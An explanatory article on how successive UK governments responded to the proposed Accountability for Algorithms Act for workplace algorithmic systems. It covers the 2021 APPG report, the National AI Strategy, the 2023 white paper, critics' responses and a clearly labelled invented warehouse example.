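# The UK government's response to the proposed Accountability for Algorithms Act, from the 2021 National AI Strategy to 2026

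## What the Accountability for Algorithms Act would have done

The Accountability for Algorithms Act is a proposed British law that would require employers and public bodies to assess how an algorithmic system may affect workers before using it, disclose the assessment and act on the findings. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research charity in London, first proposed it in 2020. *The New Frontier* (2021), a report by the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, made it the main recommendation. No government has introduced it. Conservative ministers preferred to have existing regulators apply a set of principles, and the Labour government elected in 2024 has consulted on the narrower question of whether workers need a legal say over monitoring technology.

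The parliamentary group used "algorithmic system" to mean any fully or partly automated way of making decisions, together with the human decisions around it. The term covers systems with or without AI, from a program that ranks job applicants to a simple formula that draws up a rota. The group chose this broad term because it is not always possible, or helpful, to separate AI from other software that makes significant decisions about people.

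### IFOW and the parliamentary group

The Nobel-winning economist Christopher Pissarides, the technologist Naomi Climer and the employment barrister Anna Thomas founded IFOW to study how new technology changes work. In November 2020 it also supported the then new all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the Future of Work. The Conservative MP David Davis, the Labour MP Clive Lewis and the Labour peer Jim Knight co-chaired the group at the time of its report.

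Ministers did not have to reply formally to *The New Frontier* because it came from an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), not a select committee. Select committees are formal bodies of Parliament that can summon witnesses and request documents, and the government must respond to their reports. APPGs have no such powers. In UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, the Commons Standards Committee describes them as informal groups and "not official parliamentary bodies", and King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers* notes that the government has no obligation to respond to their publications. The government's answer is therefore found in policy papers, consultations and ministers' statements.

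King's College London also warns that outside charities often run these groups' affairs, so a group's aims tend to match those of the charity behind it. That fits this case, as IFOW was the APPG's "strategic research partner" and helped to research and write the report, with money from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. *The New Frontier* shows that politicians from both main parties were willing to back IFOW's idea, but it is not an independent test of that idea.

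### From the Equality Task Force to *The New Frontier*

The idea for the Act began with news that British employers were using facial analysis software on job candidates. After this news, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) set up an Equality Task Force to examine how equality and data protection law applied to such tools (*Announcing the IFOW Equality Task Force*). Helen Mountfield QC, a barrister who specialises in equality law, chaired it. In its final report, *Mind the Gap* (October 2020), the Task Force argued that algorithms trained on past data tend to reproduce the inequalities in that data, and that existing law gives too little protection to the people who lose out.

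The Institute for the Future of Work's short companion briefing, *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*, first outlined the law. The Task Force identified seven points in a system's design and use where people make choices that can introduce bias, such as which data to select and how far to rely on the output. It wanted to hold organisations to account for those choices. Developers and employers would have to evaluate a system's effects on equality in advance and make reasonable adjustments. Workers would gain a right to know about algorithmic decisions, and a new forum of regulators could suspend a system during an investigation.

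The proposal reached Parliament within weeks. In a Westminster Hall debate that November, the SNP's Kirsten Oswald said she supported the call for the Act. IFOW's *Minister for Employment welcomes new All Party Parliamentary Group* (2020) quotes from the reply by the minister, Mims Davies. The quoted passage covers skills, retraining and "levelling up" but does not mention the Act.

IFOW published its next major report on the subject, *The Amazonian Era*, on 13 May 2021, arguing that gig-economy working practices had spread into essential services. The APPG opened its inquiry the same month, citing that report and public concern about surveillance at work, and took evidence until July. It published its findings in November, after the government had issued its National AI Strategy, and presented its proposals as a roadmap for the next phase of that strategy.

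The 2021 version was broader than the original. Employers would assess a system's effects on the whole quality of work, including a compulsory assessment of equality. The APPG suggested using IFOW's Good Work Charter as a checklist. The charter's ten principles include fair pay, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing and participation. The APPG also dropped the idea of a new forum and instead proposed strengthening the existing Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which regulators coordinate their digital work.

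### The inquiry's evidence

The APPG thanked ten experts who gave evidence at its hearings. Three had ties to IFOW. They were its head of research, one of its trustees, and Mountfield. Two more were union officials, one from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and one from Prospect. The others included academics and Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, which advised the government. Goldstaub told the inquiry that companies should be "required and encouraged" to remedy harmful effects early in a product's development. The ten included no employer that ran such systems and no firm that sold them, although the APPG said businesses had also contributed evidence.

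The journalist James Bloodworth, who had spent six months undercover in low-wage jobs, testified that managers gave him and his colleagues productivity targets and told them that other people were meeting them. The workers could not check this, and they could lose their jobs if they fell short. Abigail Gilbert, IFOW's head of research, described women cancelling care responsibilities to take last-minute shifts, and disabled workers leaving because they could not meet the required pace. These accounts show that such things happen and help explain how, but they do not show how many workplaces are like this or how much of the pressure would remain if a human manager set the targets.

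The APPG took its figures from surveys. In polling by the TUC and BritainThinks, 31% of workers agreed that staff at their workplace are consulted before new technology is introduced. The question covers all new technology, so the result is only a rough guide to algorithmic systems. It also measures what workers believe, and many know little about the software used at their workplace. In the TUC's *Technology managing people*, 89% of those who answered said that AI management tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, or that they were not sure.

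Still, the figure is probably close to the truth, because other surveys had similar results. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, found that 35% of employees or their representatives had been consulted about new technology. The Commission on Workers and Technology (2019) surveyed 820 workers whose jobs new technology had affected, and 65% said that nobody had consulted them the last time this happened. In that survey, 73% of the workers who had a say called the change positive, compared with 51% of those who had none. The gap suggests that consultation helps, but employers who consult their staff may also choose better tools and treat people better in general.

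In IFOW's own survey of members of Usdaw, the shopworkers' and distribution workers' union, 49% felt that more consultation would lead to better design and more effective use of algorithmic systems. Most respondents had not experienced such consultation, and the survey provides little evidence about office staff or workers without a union. The APPG cited only Bloodworth for its statement that non-union workplaces commonly have no consultation at all.

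The largest gap in the report's evidence is on whether its remedy, compulsory algorithmic impact assessments, would lead employers to change their systems or only to fill in a form. The APPG noted that governments elsewhere had begun to use such assessments, but it gave no results from them.

### The duty to assess

The Act's central duty would have required companies and public bodies to carry out, disclose and act on an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of whom a system may affect and how. The assessment would have begun before the system was used and continued for as long as it ran. The duty would have applied to both designers and deployers of systems, and would have included a dedicated equality assessment.

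It would not apply to every spreadsheet. The threshold is a significant impact on work or workers, and a system would meet it if, for example, it determined who gets work or on what terms. A statutory code would list the factors to weigh. Above the threshold, the APPG set out four steps:

1. Identify the individuals and groups whom the system might affect, especially vulnerable ones, before buying or deploying it. Workers always count as key stakeholders and take part from here on.
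2. Analyse the risks and work out what could prevent them.
3. Take appropriate action, by changing the design or the way the organisation uses and oversees the system, and be open about the choices made.
4. Keep assessing the effects after launch, and respond to them.

The law would state the aim and these basic requirements and leave the method to regulators and industry bodies. The APPG also wanted "an element of independent evaluation", but did not specify who would do it or who would pay. The APPG proposed no fines and no exception for small firms. In December 2021 IFOW followed up with *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a policy paper and toolkit again addressed to the next phase of the AI strategy.

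### Rights for workers and unions

A schedule to the Act would give workers a right to a full explanation of any algorithmic system used on them, covering its purpose, outcomes and significant effects, and the means of redress. They could find out which metrics an employer uses to monitor them, allocate work, set pay or impose discipline. The explanation would have to make sense to someone with no technical knowledge.

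Developers objected that a full explanation might expose their trade secrets and that workers who understood the algorithm might game it. The APPG answered with a layered model, which gives each audience the amount of detail it needs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had recommended this model with the Alan Turing Institute. Workers would learn what the system does and how to challenge it, while regulators could obtain more sensitive material on request.

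This approach protects trade secrets better than it prevents gaming. A worker who knows that the system counts items per hour already knows what to maximise, whichever layer contains the formula. The report is also inconsistent about how much workers would see. They would get a summary of the impact assessment according to the report's own summary, but "the impact assessment itself" according to a later passage.

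Workers would have a second new right, to "reasonable 'involvement'" in the design and deployment of systems likely to affect them significantly. The APPG described this as a stronger form of consultation that starts when an employer first considers a system. It did not propose a veto. The same schedule would include rights to flexible working, to disconnect outside agreed hours and to reasonable notice of shifts.

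Unions and charities could have used the rights to explanation and involvement on behalf of members who gave permission. Unions would also have had their own right to be consulted whenever an employer brought in "high-risk" AI. Outside the schedule, the APPG asked for a government fund to help the TUC train workers in AI.

### Enforcement

In 2021 the DRCF brought together regulators including the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom. The APPG wanted to add the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a planned single enforcement body for employment rights. It also wanted the forum to move beyond coordination and have its own powers to certify systems, suspend their use, impose terms and issue statutory guidance across sectors. The forum would also run regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new approaches under supervision. The APPG thought a specialist AI regulator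 might be necessary later.

Separately from the Act, the APPG asked the Cabinet Office to prepare a "Work 5.0 Strategy" on automation and the future of jobs, an idea it took from the Commons Work and Pensions Committee. The APPG was surprised that the National AI Strategy contained so little on the automation of work.

### An invented example: the warehouse

In this invented example, a company with 400 warehouse staff wants to buy software that sets shifts and hourly picking targets.

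The software would decide people's hours and, through the targets, who faces discipline. That is a significant impact, so the duty would apply. The supplier should already have assessed the product while designing it, and the company could ask for that assessment.

Before it signs a contract, the company lists the people the software could affect, including agency staff, night workers, parents and other carers, and disabled employees. It tells the workforce and the union what it is considering and involves their representatives in the assessment.

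Together they look for risks. The supplier's model bases targets on the fastest quarter of workers, which could lead to injuries among the rest. It also releases shifts two days ahead, which is hard on anyone who has to arrange childcare. In a trial, workers over 55 miss the target twice as often as younger colleagues, and this finding goes into the equality assessment.

The company must now act, so it gets the supplier to base targets on the median worker, adjusts them for disabled staff and sets a minimum of ten days' notice for shifts. It also requires a manager to review each case before a worker receives a warning. It records and discloses these decisions. If the supplier had refused to change the product, the company would have had to address the risks another way, though the APPG did not say when an employer must give up a system altogether.

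Six months after launch, the company checks the results and finds that back injuries have risen on the night shift. It lowers the night targets and updates the assessment.

Under the Act, a picker who received a warning for slow work could have asked what the software measured, how it set her target and how to contest the decision. Bloodworth and his colleagues lacked this information. Her union could have asked on her behalf if she agreed. If the company had skipped the assessment or ignored its findings, the DRCF could have suspended the software or set conditions on its use.

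Much of this process depends on the company's own judgement. A less careful employer could follow the same steps, decide that the original targets were reasonable and write that down. Catching this would require independent evaluation and an active regulator, both of which the APPG described only in outline.

### The argument for a single law

The APPG argued that existing data protection, equality and labour law did not fully cover the harms of algorithmic systems. Data protection law mainly governs how organisations handle information on individuals. It has its own impact assessments, but the APPG could only encourage employers to disclose them. Equality law forbids discrimination, but Mountfield told the inquiry that it does not generally oblige employers or software designers to consider discrimination in advance. Public bodies do have a proactive equality duty, which the APPG wanted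 to extend to private firms. Labour law contains a right to consultation, but the inquiry found little consultation when employers introduced algorithmic systems.

A punishing target that applies equally to everyone on a shift may be hard to challenge under any of these. Harm to a group can be just as hard to prove, because the software sorts people by shared characteristics but each worker sees only their own result.

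The argument is plausible, but the Task Force supported it partly with the Institute for the Future of Work's *Equality Task Force* case studies, which draw on research and real uses but have fictional companies and technical details. They show where the law might fail someone, but do not show that it has. *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, an article in the journal *Amicus Curiae*, gives some academic support on equality law. It also identifies gaps in protection where AI contributes to decisions, while noting how little had been written on the question.

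The APPG's other reason was that work "is not a 'sector'". A hospital, a university and a warehouse can all buy the same scheduling software, and each industry's regulator would have to deal with it separately. By contrast, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data, held in its review of bias in algorithms that the details of standards had to be settled "within each sector and use case", though it accepted that some principles apply everywhere.

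The APPG also expected detailed guidance for each sector, so the two positions are close. They differ over whether that guidance should come under an Act of Parliament. IFOW's director had been one of three independent advisers to the CDEI review. She supported its findings but argued that the review could not achieve its aims without new legislation.

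## The National AI Strategy and the 2022 policy paper

The Conservative government explained why it preferred sector-by-sector regulation two months before the APPG published *The New Frontier*. Nadine Dorries, the digital secretary, announced the government's AI plans on 22 September 2021 in a statement, UK Parliament's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan, mostly for research, skills, computing power and investment. Its third part covered governance and aimed for "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

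The strategy's chapter on governance does not mention the Act. The strategy came too early to answer the APPG, but the original proposal from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had been public since October 2020. IFOW's director, Anna Thomas, argued in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020) that an early law would help British industry, much as medical regulation makes the country attractive to life sciences firms. People close to the government probably knew of the proposal. According to IFOW, Task Force members from the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had helped to develop it, and Logan Graham, who had led a piece of research for IFOW, had since become an adviser on AI at No 10.

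### The case for leaving it to regulators

The government had held the same position since 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The strategy gave four reasons for it:

- It is hard to say where AI begins and ends. Many of the harms are older problems in a new form, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing.
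- A general law can cover only so much, because someone still has to settle the details for each use.
- Regulators had already started to respond, and could move faster than a government trying to agree rules for every sector.
- AI arrives together with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large platforms, so it is simpler to regulate a risky use as a whole.

The difficulty of defining AI is a weaker argument against the Accountability for Algorithms Act than against a law about AI, because the Act did not depend on a definition of AI. The argument about speed is stronger, since regulators can act without waiting for Parliament. But they can use only the powers they already have, and IFOW complained that those powers left gaps.

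The strategy admitted that the approach had problems. Regulators might make contradictory demands, or each might assume that another was dealing with an issue. Rules might also form too narrowly around data protection, although many AI systems use no personal data. It therefore left three options open:

1. Remove existing rules where evidence shows that they hold back innovation unnecessarily.
2. Keep the sector-based approach and make sure that regulators can work flexibly within their remits.
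3. Add "cross-sector principles or rules, specific to AI", to make regulation more consistent.

The government planned to choose between these options, or propose another, in a white paper in early 2022. The third option came closest to what IFOW wanted, but it could have meant anything from brief guidance to an Act of Parliament.

### Reactions to the strategy

IFOW responded on the day the government published the strategy. Thomas (2021), in *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy*, welcomed the plan and its ambition to lead the world in responsible technology. She called a proposed hub for AI technical standards an important first step, but said the strategy should go "hand in hand" with an Accountability for Algorithms Act. She also wanted ministers to discuss new digital rights for workers.

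The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work was more critical in November. It objected that the government had promised in the strategy to protect the country's fundamental values without specifying what they were or how they would shape regulation. This is only partly fair, because the strategy does list values, including fairness, liberty, democracy and respect for human rights, in a passage on international agreements. However, it does not explain how they would guide regulators at home. The group proposed using the principles of good work for that purpose.

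The APPG complained that automation was "only lightly referenced" in the strategy. A week after the strategy appeared, the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on technology, which the APPG thought took the effects on work more seriously.

The APPG also said that the strategy concentrated on attracting AI specialists and neglected ordinary workers' understanding of AI. The strategy did promise short AI training courses and research into the skills that employees need to use AI. Those measures would help people to work with AI, but a warehouse picker who wants to question a target needs different knowledge. Later spending also favoured specialists. By May 2022 ministers were citing 2,500 postgraduate conversion courses in AI and 1,000 additional PhD places.

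Lawyers at the firm CMS compared the two documents in *Artificial Intelligence at Work and “people first” AI Regulation*. They wrote that the government appeared to put innovation first, while the proposed Act put people first, but that both documents allowed for cross-sector rules to fill the gaps between regulators. They also warned that under the Act employers might accidentally disclose confidential information and face more whistleblowing claims.

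### Ministers' replies

Searches of written answers and Hansard (the official record of debates) from 2021 to March 2023 found no ministerial reply that names the Accountability for Algorithms Act, though one may exist. When the APPG published its report, Computer Weekly's *New law needed to rein in AI-powered workplace surveillance* quoted MPs and union leaders but no minister.

Ministers did answer questions on related subjects. On 9 September 2021 an MP asked the digital department whether it had discussed "clear statutory guidance for businesses on algorithmic systems operating in the workplace" with the ICO. The minister, Julia Lopez, said in a reply republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Business*, 2021) that the department and the ICO talked regularly. She referred to the ICO's existing guidance for employers and on AI, and said workers with concerns could call its helpline,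 but did not say whether statutory guidance would follow.

The Cabinet Office received a question on the same day about algorithmic accountability in the public sector. The minister, Michael Ellis, replied that the government was developing ways to make its use of algorithms more transparent and had created a job description for data ethicists (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2021).

The government came closest to a refusal on equality law. In an answer that autumn (also on Parallel Parliament), it said that it was for the courts to apply the law to new technology and that it had "no plans" to amend the Equality Act 2010. The APPG's plan for an equality duty on private firms would probably have required amending the Act.

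### "Data: a new direction"

Meanwhile, the government was considering loosening a protection that workers already had. From 10 September to 19 November 2021 it ran "Data: a new direction", a consultation on data protection law. The National AI Strategy said that organisations could find the law complex or confusing when they developed or used AI, and that this might discourage them from adopting the technology.

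For workers, the most important part concerned Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant would be one example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but in most of these cases the person can still ask for a human to review the decision.

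In June 2021 a government taskforce on regulatory reform had recommended scrapping these safeguards, as Computer Weekly reported. In the consultation, the government asked for views on that idea and on whether Article 22 worked well in general. It suggested human review might become impractical as automated decisions became more common. Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect, who had given evidence to the APPG, said the government should update workers' rights instead of weakening them.

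Parliamentarians disagreed too. In a Lords debate on 25 May 2022 (Hansard, 2022), the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called the proposals "a backward step". The Conservative peer Chris Holmes thought the GDPR was probably too prescriptive and had not necessarily protected people better.

In June 2022 the government dropped the idea of removing Article 22, which most respondents had opposed. The data bill it introduced the following month would have allowed solely automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as people could challenge them and obtain human review, with stricter limits on decisions that relied on sensitive data. That bill never became law, but the data law passed in 2025 made a similar change.

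The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) used the planned bill to renew its own campaign. Its paper *Is it time for a UK Accountability for Algorithms Act?* (2022) described a "hybrid act" that would borrow principles from data protection, health and safety, and environmental law. At an APPG event, Brittany Smith of the American research institute Data & Society had called for organisations to publish the results of impact assessments so that people could hold companies to account. A Canadian official described his government's use of impact assessments, which it had required for automated decisions since 2019. IFOW's account of the event gives no figures on whether the assessments had changed any systems, so the main gap in the APPG's evidence remained.

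### The transparency standard

The consultation had also asked about making public bodies report on their use of algorithms. Ten days after it closed, the Cabinet Office published a standard for such reports, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It gives public bodies a common format for describing the algorithmic tools they use and why they use them.

Lord Agnew, the minister responsible, gave the government's reasons for the algorithmic transparency standard in Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021). Research bodies including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had called for more transparency to help manage risks, allow scrutiny and build public trust. Several public bodies would try out the standard, and the Cabinet Office would then revise it.

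The standard was voluntary, although the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended a mandatory transparency duty for the public sector in 2020, and so had the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, as the UK Government noted in its strategy. In the May 2022 debate, Clement-Jones complained that nobody was checking compliance and that there was little sign of a public register. The Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, told a Commons committee that the standard would have limited value unless it became compulsory and required enough detail for people to understand how a public body had reached a decision about them.

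Later in 2023 a peer asked about the case for a legal duty. The government replied that the standard was "maturing" and still evolving, according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2024 it made the standard mandatory for central government departments through policy rather than legislation. A year later the Lords passed a bill from Clement-Jones that would have required public authorities to assess their algorithmic systems. In Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2025), the Labour government said it shared his wish for safe and transparent tools, and he replied that it was not going far enough.

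The standard did not cover private employers, but IFOW saw it as something to build on. Thomas (2021), in *IFOW Newsletter December 2021*, called it "excellent" and reported that the government was also considering a unified impact assessment as a form of "assurance". In the strategy, assurance means services such as audits, certification and impact assessments, which help outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy. The government expected these services to become a significant industry, so it was interested in impact assessments mainly as something that organisations would choose to buy. IFOW and the APPG wanted the law to require them.

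### The July 2022 policy paper

The promised white paper did not appear in early 2022. In the May debate, Clement-Jones said that the government still seemed to be arguing internally about whether to have a single framework or separate ones for each sector. He thought that accountability and transparency, at least, needed some rules across the whole economy. Lord Parkinson, answering for the government, said that the white paper would come "later this year" (Hansard, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022). He said that regulation should suit its context and be proportionate to the actual effect on people, but also be coherent enough to avoid confusing businesses and the public. Ministers were therefore considering cross-cutting principles.

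On 18 July 2022 the government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, which set out its official plan. Existing regulators would apply six principles in their own fields, covering matters such as safety, transparency, fairness and redress. There would be no new regulator, and the principles would have no statutory force, at least at first.

The paper argued that the risks of AI depend on how people use it, and that regulators best understand the uses in their own fields. It added that principles would be easier to revise as the technology changed if they were not set in law. It said regulators should focus on serious risks rather than hypothetical ones, to avoid unnecessary obstacles to innovation. The paper did not rule out legislation later.

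From the strategy's three options, the government kept the sector-based approach and added cross-sector principles, but not cross-sector rules. This moved it some way towards the APPG, which had also wanted common principles with detailed guidance for each sector. However, the APPG wanted to put the principles into law and attach a duty to them. Under the government's plan, an employer who ignored the principles would not break any new law.

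It was also unclear who would apply them in an ordinary workplace, because no regulator has overall responsibility for how employers set targets or share out shifts. Thomas had rejected this kind of approach in 2020, when she wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had not worked, and that even statutory guidance would not work.

### The Warman review

Separately, in 2022 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, to review the future of work. Warman had earlier reported on technology companies for *The Daily Telegraph*, according to a biography from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work.

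Warman wrote to the prime minister in September 2022, the month Johnson left office. His letter identified four areas to explore: people and place, skills and capabilities, regulation and workers' rights, and AI and automation. The review could therefore have covered both the automation of jobs, which the APPG had found missing from the strategy, and the legal questions behind the proposed Act.

Thomas (2023), in *IFOW Newsletter March 2023*, announced that Warman had become co-chair of the APPG alongside Jim Knight and would complete the review there on a cross-party basis, with IFOW as research partner. The review had begun at the prime minister's request, but ministers did not have to respond to the APPG's reports.

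## The 2023 white paper and its rejection of a new law

On 29 March 2023, about a year later than planned, the government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, confirmed the July 2022 plan to rely on existing regulators and shared principles, without a new law at first.

### How the framework would work

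The government cut the six principles of 2022 to five:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People whom a system directly affects should have enough information to enforce their rights.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
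- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to contest a harmful decision.

Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its own field and issue guidance. The government gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose shortlisting software may disadvantage groups that employers have rarely hired. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the ICO would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which might recommend checks for bias, an AI impact assessment and a way for candidates to contest the result. The APPG wanted much the same from employers, but as a legal duty. Guidance could recommend measures beyond existing law but could not require them.

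A new team inside government would keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones, check how well the framework was working and help regulators avoid contradicting each other. It would have no power over employers, unlike the strengthened DRCF that the APPG had wanted. The government also decided against a new cross-sector AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and get in the way of existing regulators.

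The framework also covered fewer systems than the Accountability for Algorithms Act would have. The government defined AI as adaptive, meaning that it finds patterns in data that people may not easily see, and autonomous, meaning that it can make some decisions without a person's continuing control. A simple formula used to draw up a rota is neither, so the principles would not apply to it, however bad the rota was for staff.

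### The reasons against legislating

The UK government wrote that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation". It also wanted to be able to respond quickly as the technology changed. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, had improved faster than expected in the previous four years. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation. Ministers wanted more evidence before deciding on a law. They were also worried about small companies, because most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and cannot easily spare staff to deal with complicated rules.

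The objection that the Act would be too rigid is weak, because regulators and industry bodies could have updated the method of assessment without going back to Parliament. The cost objection is stronger, because the duty would have applied to small firms too.

The government accepted part of the case for common rules. Businesses had complained that AI fell under a "complex patchwork" of legal requirements and that the lack of cross-cutting regulation left them uncertain. Ministers hoped that shared principles would solve this without a statute.

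### The "due regard" duty

After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Some regulators had warned that they might otherwise lack the legal basis to consider the principles.

A regulator with this duty would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could still decide that its field needed no action. The duty would apply only to regulators, so an employer would have no new obligations unless a regulator used its existing powers to impose some. The government also said it would not introduce the duty if its monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

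### The warehouse under the white paper

Suppose the invented warehouse company buys its scheduling software under this framework. The ICO could act under the UK GDPR if the company misused its workers' data. The EHRC could use the Equality Act 2010 to look into the higher failure rate among workers over 55, and health and safety inspectors could investigate the back injuries. None of them is responsible for deciding whether a picking target is generally too high or whether two days' notice of a shift is too short. The company would not have to assess the software's effects on the quality of work as a whole, involve its workers in such an assessment or disclose the results. It could keep the original targets as long as they broke no existing law.

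The law firm AWO tested a similar case for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It considered three invented situations in which AI harms someone, and judged how well the law would protect them:

| | AI that manages shifts | AI that assesses mortgage applicants using biometric data | Government chatbot that advises benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements to consider in advance | Limited | Medium | Low |
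| Chance that a regulator would prevent the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Person's ability to discover and prove the harm | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Practical to enforce that right | No | Yes | Yes |

Mortgage applicants do better mainly because financial services have a strong regulator and a free ombudsman. A worker would have to bring a civil claim over a breach of data protection law. An employment tribunal could hear claims about discrimination and some dismissals, but it could not help a worker whose only complaint was that conditions had become worse.

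These are lawyers' judgements about invented cases, and AWO assumed that Parliament would pass the government's bill to loosen data protection law. The bill failed, so the law in force was somewhat more protective than the one AWO assessed. But most of the weaknesses in the shift example, such as the need to go to court and the limits of employment tribunals, did not depend on the bill.

### IFOW's response

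IFOW (2023) reacted calmly in a newsletter on 3 April, summarising the five principles and noting that the government expected to add a statutory duty. IFOW repeated its argument, made since 2020, that the government must give regulators and the DRCF more capacity, resources and powers. It added that effects on good work "must also be forefronted rather than ignored", and that the government's planned pilots should include thorough impact assessments and give workers a share in governing the technology.

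The newsletter does not mention the Accountability for Algorithms Act. IFOW may not have given up on the Act, but it now had a practical reason to work within the government's framework. That same week, with support from the ICO, it launched a voluntary version of the assessment the Act would have required, and it hoped regulators and ministers would adopt the voluntary version.

Gilbert, Thomas and Barnard, in *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, set out a method that follows the Act's four steps quite closely:

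1. The employer brings together the people responsible for the system, records the main design choices and makes an initial assessment of the risks.
2. It identifies who may be affected and decides how to choose the workers it will consult.
3. It analyses the likely effects, using IFOW's Good Work Charter and accounts of how people would experience the system.
4. It draws up a plan to reduce the harm, which can include changes to the design and new entitlements or rewards for staff.
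5. It keeps evaluating the system and acting on what it finds.

The government put IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* on its website. In the website entry, IFOW also recommended permanent workplace forums, where managers and workers' representatives would monitor the system and deal with challenges to it. IFOW argued that the white paper's focus on outcomes in particular settings called for such detailed, local work.

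A careful employer could therefore do most of what the APPG wanted without waiting for Parliament, but employers could also ignore the whole process. IFOW's *Good work recognised as a means for advancing responsible AI* quotes praise from the head of AI governance at the Alan Turing Institute, but that does not show how many employers would use the assessment or whether it would change their systems.

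IFOW may also have answered the government's formal consultation, which ran until 21 June, but searches found no submission.

### The critics and the case for waiting

Other organisations were more critical. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, welcomed the central team but thought the framework left large gaps. Its main examples included recruitment and employment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, even in industries that have a strong regulator for other purposes. The ICO and EHRC cover the whole economy, but AWO thought it unrealistic to rely on them because they lacked the necessary powers, resources and information. AWO added that the two regulators had not always fully used the powers they had, a problem that a new law alone would not solve.

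This is the most important objection for the warehouse, and giving the principles legal force would not have been enough to answer it.

The institute also doubted that the "due regard" duty would achieve much, since a regulator might satisfy it by briefly stating that it had considered the principles. The institute wanted regulators to report to Parliament on their progress against set measures. It warned that without any duty, regulators might have to ignore a principle that conflicted with their existing legal obligations.

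Critics also objected that the white paper gave people no new way to challenge a decision. The government had said that its initial approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress". The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested an AI ombudsman who could take up complaints from workers as well as consumers. It also opposed the data protection bill, since the government was relying on existing law to control AI while asking Parliament to weaken part of that law. This inconsistency was serious for workers because data protection law was one of the few laws that applied to the software.

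In their *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023), Albert Sanchez-Graells and colleagues at the University of Bristol Law School disputed the government's claim that its principles formed a clear and unified framework or improved on the existing patchwork. Their criticism applies to employers too, because a company that had to follow data protection, equality and employment law before the white paper still had to follow all three afterwards, and now had five principles to interpret as well. Joint guidance could make this easier if regulators produced it.

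Some criticism was less about the workplace. *Hurt first, fix later* (Leslie, Summers and Agerbak, 2023), written for the Public Law Project, was about public authorities' use of AI in areas such as immigration, welfare and policing. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023) made a general proposal that came closer to the Act, asking for mandatory risk assessments and clear transparency standards.

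The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* was the most detailed response about work. The TUC agreed that rules should suit their context, but called the white paper's lack of specific provision for the workplace "a serious omission". It described the "due regard" duty as a step in the right direction and also asked for employment legislation, including a duty to consult unions about high-risk AI. To argue that enforcement was weak, the TUC pointed out that the ICO had decided 84 matters in a year while employment tribunals in England and Wales had issued 11,155 judgments. The comparison is rough, because the two bodies do different work and the tribunals' figure covers every kind of employment dispute.

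The CBI, a business group that directly represents more than 1,100 companies, opened its paper *AI regulation* with the prime minister's pledge to grow the economy. According to the UK government, industry strongly supported starting without legislation because this was more flexible and less burdensome, although some businesses wanted the government to go further.

The best argument for the government's approach is that ministers could learn from it before committing to a law, since nobody knew in 2023 which uses of the new language models would cause the most trouble. But the harms the APPG had described, such as impossible targets and shifts at short notice, came from software that employers were already using, and waiting to see how chatbots developed would not reveal much more about those harms.

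### The February 2024 response

The government published its reply to the consultation in February 2024. It had received 409 written responses and spoken to another 364 people at meetings and workshops. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) records that over half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them well. Most supported the "due regard" duty, and about a third wanted further, targeted legislation. Most also said that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not represent the public.

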